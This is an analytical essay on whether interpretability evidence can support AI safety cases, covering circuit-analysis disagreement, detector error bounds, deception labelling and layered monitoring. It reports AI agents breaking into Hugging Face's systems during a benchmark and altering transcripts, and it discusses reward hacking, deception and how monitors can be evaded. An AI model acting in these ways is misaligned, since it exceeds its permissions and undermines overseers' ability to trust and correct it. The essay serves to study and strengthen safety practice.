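Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers. It averages the activations' effects on later computation across many positions in text, some of which add noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. This version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the result as preliminary. A developer who had cited the original lens as evidence that a concept was absent would have to run the analysis again.

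By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what Nanda and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability. The team chooses problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI go well, and measures progress by experiment. Nanda and colleagues also wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on large models acting as agents over long chains of reasoning.

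Investigators apparently used no evidence from model internals when they examined a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had made small-scale alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability, and reports the same of OpenAI's own account. By the time of the investigation, METR could no longer query the main model involved.

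### Would two analysts file the same statement?

A safety case is hard to review if its interpretability evidence depends on who did the analysis. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested for this dependence in statements that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The law requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic and to assess the measures that help people interpret its outputs. People subject to certain automated decisions also have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. A circuit could supply some of this content, but earlier work had shown that a network can have many valid circuits.

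Mahale used GPT-2 Small and the task of completing sentences such as the one about Ana and Ben. The analyst makes seven choices:

- how to score the importance of each connection
- how to switch off the rest of the network
- which altered prompts to use for this
- how to measure the circuit's performance
- how high a threshold to set
- how to word the prompts
- which random seed to use when sampling them

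Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

One of the scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the network the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time.

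The most common statement, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in the early layers. The second most common, reached in 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mostly in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of defensible analyses agree on it, depending on the regulator's tolerance. The most common statement here falls below all three thresholds. Even the simplest statement for a person affected by a decision differed in 39.5% of pairs, although it had only two possible versions.

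| Change to the comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same way of switching off the rest | 70.1% |
| Same measure of performance | 59.4% |
| No mention of size in the statement | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, and no mention of size | 27.1% |

Much of the disagreement was therefore about size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. The figure in the last row is still above the 20% instability threshold Mahale set in advance. It understates the problem for circuits small enough to read, because all the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, which lowers the average. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed when the statement included size.

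The discovered circuits weren't arbitrary, since 27.5% of pairs gave different statements, compared with 42.3% of pairs of random circuits of equal size. (Without the control for size, the random circuits looked more stable, because a large random circuit touches every component and can produce only one statement.) But the median pair of discovered circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits agreed little more than chance would predict on which examples they succeeded on (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is evidence against the reassuring possibility that the analysts had found one mechanism and described it in different ways.

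The smallest circuits, about a third of the total, got only about half the examples right. A competent analyst might refuse to submit circuits that perform this poorly, and excluding them could raise or lower the disagreement rate. The 73.2% figure also weights every combination of choices equally, whereas analysts would probably favour a few standard ones. The combinations that passed the threshold were also unbalanced, with nearly all circuits kept under one performance measure and only 22% under another.

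The study covers one old, small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but hasn't run it, and doesn't know whether larger models would show more disagreement or less. All the options came from a single software library, so including other defensible methods might widen the disagreement.

Agreement among analyses would not make a statement true either. All 2,692 analyses that found circuits of 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, but random circuits of those sizes also agreed with one another every time.

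## Can a safety argument from interpretability escape the theorems?

A theorem applies only when all of its assumptions hold, so a safety case can escape it by showing that one of them is false for the system.

| Assumption | Where it matters | Evidence that would let a safety case drop it |
|---|---|---|
| The model class is rich | Attributions, feature visualizations | A proof or design choice that excludes the other model in the pair, such as a certified limit on how fast the slope changes |
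| Only the worst case counts | Attributions, feature visualizations, hardness results | Error rates on many trained models with known answers, and reasons to think the deployed model resembles them |
| The user has only the explanation | Attributions, feature visualizations | Results of running the model on changed inputs, or a check that reads its weights |
| The method obeys fixed axioms | Completeness with linearity; faithful, stable and full rankings | A method without those properties that has passed tests on the question the user is asking |
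| Any alignment map is allowed | Matching a network to an algorithm | Success on new inputs with a simple map, and a loss of ability when researchers remove the variable |
| The claim covers every input | Short explanations, certificates of alignment | Records of which inputs occur in use, and limits that stop attackers from searching for others |

If a safety argument drops one of a theorem's assumptions, the theorem no longer rules out the claim, but the developer still needs a reason to believe it. Worst-case scoring is probably the hardest assumption to replace. Suppose a tool gives the right answer for 95 of 100 trained models in which researchers planted flaws. The tool still fails on some pair of models, but the developer can argue that such models are uncommon. That argument applies to a new model only if it resembles the 100 tested, and a frontier model whose flaws arose by accident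 may not.

### "The model ignores this feature, because its attribution is zero"

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies directly to this argument if the score comes from integrated gradients or marginal SHAP. The developer needs an extra premise that rules out models that respond to the feature even though its score is 0.

Suppose a lender designs its model so that a higher income never lowers the output. If integrated gradients uses a single baseline whose income is below the applicant's, the slopes it adds up for income are all zero or positive. A total of 0 then means that the output doesn't respond to income anywhere on the line from the baseline to the applicant. The output might still respond to an income above the applicant's, which is the change most applicants would ask about.

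It is usually easier to change the feature and check whether the model's output changes. A hospital can add the watermark to 300 X-rays that lack it and run the classifier again. If no diagnosis changes, the hospital has direct evidence that the watermark rarely matters. The safety argument then doesn't depend on the attribution, even if the attribution suggested the test.

### "We found the mechanism, and it is benign"

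If the researchers allowed any alignment map, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies, and the match is no evidence that the network uses the mechanism. With linear maps the theorem does not apply, but parasite features can still produce a perfect match. The developer therefore needs the premises that the network uses this mechanism and that nothing else in the network produces the behaviour people fear.

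In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a circuit that a model uses to answer the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which leads to the answer "Austin". Even a perfect account of this circuit would explain only how the model answers one kind of question. Amodei writes that researchers had found a small number of circuits by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

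A network can also use different parts when the prompt changes. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model were presumably involved as well.

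The claim that a component is benign also needs evidence. A component that tracks what the user believes could help a model teach or deceive, so its effect depends on which other components use it.

A compact proof would avoid these problems, but nobody has one for a large model. Without such a proof, the premise that nothing else is dangerous has to rest on a search.

### "We searched the internals and found no dangerous mechanism"

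No theorem rules out every safety argument from interpretability. The two-model argument applies whenever some model with the dangerous mechanism would pass the same search. The developer needs the premise that the search would probably have found the mechanism if it were there.

Amodei's figures show how much depends on this premise. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Suppose the chance of a dangerous feature is 10% before the search, and the search covers 3% of the places where it could be. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still

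$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.97}{0.1 \times 0.97 + 0.9} \approx 0.097,$$

or 9.7%. The true reduction could be even smaller, since a search is more likely to find features that are often active, and a dangerous one might be active only rarely.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata is much more optimistic about coverage. The essay, from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that people can study a network's neurons directly, without first breaking its activations into hypothesised features. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Of these sides, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% were not yet understood. The percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, and on how much weight one gives to weak activations.

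If the dangerous mechanism were a single neuron, and reviewers would recognise it unless it fell in a 3% remainder, a clean search would reduce the chance that it exists from 10% to 0.3%. But a dangerous mechanism could also consist of neurons that are each harmless. For example, reviewers could easily understand and correctly label a neuron that responds to mentions of audits and another that responds to deleting files, but still miss a circuit that deletes files before an audit.

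In the experiments with lying models described earlier, *The Secret Agenda* found that features labelled as deceptive also failed when researchers used them to steer the model. But the activations as a whole, without labels, still helped to distinguish compliant from non-compliant behaviour. A developer might therefore do better with a detector that uses all the activations, even though nobody can interpret it.

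### "A detector built on activations catches the behaviour at a measured rate"

None of the impossibility theorems applies to this argument, because the developer measures the detector's errors instead of inferring them from an explanation. The argument also assumes that the test cases have correct labels and resemble the cases that will occur in use.

Suppose a detector catches all 300 of 300 independent examples of the behaviour. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of this result is $(1-m)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

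$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If a detector misses none of $n$ test cases, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most roughly $3/n$ of cases like those tested. If the miss rate were any higher, a run with no misses would happen less than 5% of the time. For 300 cases, the limit is about 1%.

| Test result | Upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
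| No misses in 300 independent cases | 1.0% |
| One miss in 300 independent cases | 1.6% |
| No misses in 3,000 independent cases | 0.1% |
| No misses in 300 versions of 10 scenarios | 26% |
| No misses in 300 independent cases, but 10% of real cases are of an untested kind | 10.9% |

The 26% figure assumes that the detector either catches every version of a scenario or misses them all, so 300 versions provide only 10 independent results. The last row allows for the detector missing every case of the untested kind. More tests of the same kind would barely lower that row's 10.9% limit, because 10 of those percentage points come from cases the tests don't include.

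Detectors of this kind already work for misuse, where testers can write harmful requests themselves. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes two such systems, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, neither of which tests for misaligned goals. Both first run activation probes, which need little compute, and then pass suspicious cases to a language model. Google DeepMind found that known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried for detecting cyberattack requests.

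Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, also provides real examples, because researchers can often check whether an agent did the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes probes that detect it as it happens.

### Which lies count?

Strategic deception is much harder to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

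A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. Its owner now has a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. One could test this by varying what the listener seems to know and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

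Role-play makes labelling harder still. MASK, an honesty benchmark, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer, but it rarely guessed this for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made the model more suspicious, but the model wrote the stage directions without being asked it.

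A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that a false statement is no longer a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But after the MASK prompts, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always got it to identify itself correctly. A researcher who labelled both sets of false statements as deception would be mixing two different things.

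The model's written reasoning could supply better labels, since a stated plan to deceive is hard to misread. But every positive example would then contain such a plan, so a detector could catch all 300 positive examples by recognising talk of deception and still miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down. Training a model to deceive doesn't fully solve the problem either. It may teach the model a reflex, and if it also teaches the model not to confess, researchers can no longer confirm its beliefs by asking.

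Models that recognise tests cause two problems. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, which leaves researchers with no examples of deception. Or it may act out deception in an obviously fictional scenario, so that every example of deception also contains the model's representation of fiction. A probe trained on these examples might learn to detect fiction instead of deception. It would then do well in testing but fail in use, where the model believes the situation is real. Researchers can look for this mistake by including honest characters in equally fictional scenarios, and by using prompts that models find plausible.

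Smith and colleagues don't claim that a detector trained on simple lies would fail on strategic ones. It might still work, but only if something inside the model is consistently present in both. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece reveals an attack by another. The program may have no component for discovered attacks, because each one comes separately from a general search for good moves. If strategic deception arises in a similar way, there may be no common signal for a probe to find.

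### "Interpretability turned up a problem, which behaviour then confirmed"

No theorem rules out this argument. A tool that is wrong in the worst case can still point to a real problem, and the behavioural test filters out false leads. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

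Behavioural confirmation matters most for tools that translate activations into text. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that these tools can hallucinate the thoughts they are supposed to monitor. If a tool invents a plan to sabotage some code, researchers can look for the sabotage and discard the report if they find none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar check in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

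The argument needs no extra premise to conclude that the model has this problem. To conclude that the repaired model is safe, the developer needs two more premises: that the repair removed the problem rather than just its visible signs, and that no other serious problem remains. The second premise is another claim about what a search would have found.

Comparing the results of two separate searches for problems can help estimate how many remain. Suppose one team finds eight problems and another finds ten, with four in common. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it may have found roughly half of all problems, which would make 20 in total. Together the teams found 14 different problems, leaving about six. This assumes that the problems one team found were no easier for the other team to find than the rest. If both teams used the same tools, they would tend to find the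 same problems, and the number remaining would probably be higher than six.

### The case for an MRI

Amodei's strongest argument is that behaviour is poor evidence about deceit. *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares testing a model by talking to it with identifying terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. A scan of the model's internals would be better if it was very likely to find tendencies to lie, seek power or give in to jailbreaks. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

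The weakness of behavioural tests doesn't show that internal tests are stronger. As the calculation with 30 million features showed, a scan that misses most dangerous mechanisms barely reduces the developer's doubt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that mechanistic interpretability could support safety cases if it were thorough enough, and treats it as a research frontier to outperform methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's interpretability team no longer makes full understanding its main aim, which counts against the 2027 target but doesn't settle whether interpretability can succeed later.

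Amodei can reply that the need for interpretability has grown. Lindsey expects people to learn less from a model's outputs and written reasoning as more of its thinking happens internally, and so considers better monitoring of activations more urgent. This is a good reason to do the research, but a safety case can rely only on what the tools can already do.

### The case against mechanisms

The critics' strongest argument is about compression. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can keep only a short explanation in mind. According to an article in AI Frontiers, shortening the explanation removes the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a practical version of Rao's theorem. The article also gives a reason to doubt that models reason in steps people can follow, which is that people can't fully explain many of their own decisions.

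The track record supports some of this pessimism. A 2020 study that the article cites found that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. Such a map can't show what the network learned in those layers. Google DeepMind's researchers had also expected probes built on sparse-autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data because people could interpret the features. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that prediction was mostly false. On the task of detecting harmful intent, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline.

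However, a safety case has to establish whether a model has particular dangerous properties, which doesn't require a short description of everything the model does. Even a very complicated model could have a simple internal sign of one of those properties. If Cammarata is right about neurons, the critics have also underestimated how much of a network people can understand, though the evidence so far comes from a preliminary audit.

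AI Frontiers recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. The article reports that researchers have used such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack. A developer who used them in a safety case would need the same evidence as for any other detector. Showing that the patterns can steer the model wouldn't be enough, as the example of the supposed carry variable showed.

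### The case for a portfolio

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability was the most realistic way to detect deception reliably, but now thinks neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a breakthrough. Critics demand near-certainty from behavioural testing, but interpretability also has deep problems, including tool errors and the overlap of concepts inside the network. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes work, though they are a "really boring technique", and would still use interpretability as one layer among several, because a flawed method can catch something the others miss.

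*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach will gradually lead researchers to give up on understanding. If they keep only the methods that beat a benchmark, they may end up with tools that score well for reasons nobody knows. Nanda's team reasonably answers that it spent much of 2024 improving technical measures of sparse autoencoders and learned far more once it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda say researchers lack good practical tasks for strategic deception. A developer also has to show that another layer fails in different cases from the existing ones, because its value depends on that.

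### When layers help

Suppose each layer misses 10% of cases, and the developer raises an alarm if any layer detects a problem. If the misses are independent, adding layers quickly makes the system very reliable. The last column instead assumes that 5% of cases evade every layer, perhaps because the model can hide them, and that the remaining misses are independent.

| Number of layers | Missed by all, independent misses | Missed by all, 5% evade every layer |
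|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

If the layers share a weakness, the third adds almost nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that it should be hard for a model to hide deception from a sufficiently capable AI agent that can use diverse tools, such as probes, circuit discovery and steering. That seems plausible if the tools fail in different cases. But tools that researchers validated on the same unrealistic examples could share a weakness even if they work quite differently.

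A developer can check for this by running two detectors on the same 300 positive cases. If each misses 10% independently, about three cases should get past both. With the shared weakness in the table, about 16 should. Testing each detector separately isn't enough, since each would miss about 30 cases either way. If the weakness appears only when a model classifies the situation as real, the joint test won't reveal it either.

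How the developer combines the layers also matters. Suppose a probe and a language model each miss 10% of harmful cases and raise false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the system sends a case to the language model only when the probe flags it, both must flag a harmful case to catch it, so the system misses 19% of harmful cases and raises false alarms on 0.01% of harmless ones. If either can raise the alarm, the system misses 1% of harmful cases and raises false alarms on about 2% of harmless ones.

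| Rule for raising an alarm | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector flags the case | 1% | 1.99% |
| Both detectors flag the case | 19% | 0.01% |

Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm is sensible when false alarms are the main concern, as they may be for a company screening millions of ordinary conversations. But a safety case can't then claim that the second detector makes up for the first one's misses.

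Some combinations of safeguards are likely to fail together. If researchers label a probe's training examples by reading a model's written reasoning, the probe may depend on the same stated intentions as a monitor that reads the reasoning directly. Both could then miss a plan that the model never writes down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. If the written reasoning becomes less informative, a developer who had counted the probe and the monitor as independent could lose much of the benefit of both at once.

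Limiting what an agent can do is a better complement to a probe. If an agent has no permission to delete backups, the restriction works whether or not anyone detects the agent's intentions. Someone might configure the permissions wrongly, but there is little reason to expect that mistake to coincide with the cases a probe misses, unless the agent can find and exploit the mistake.
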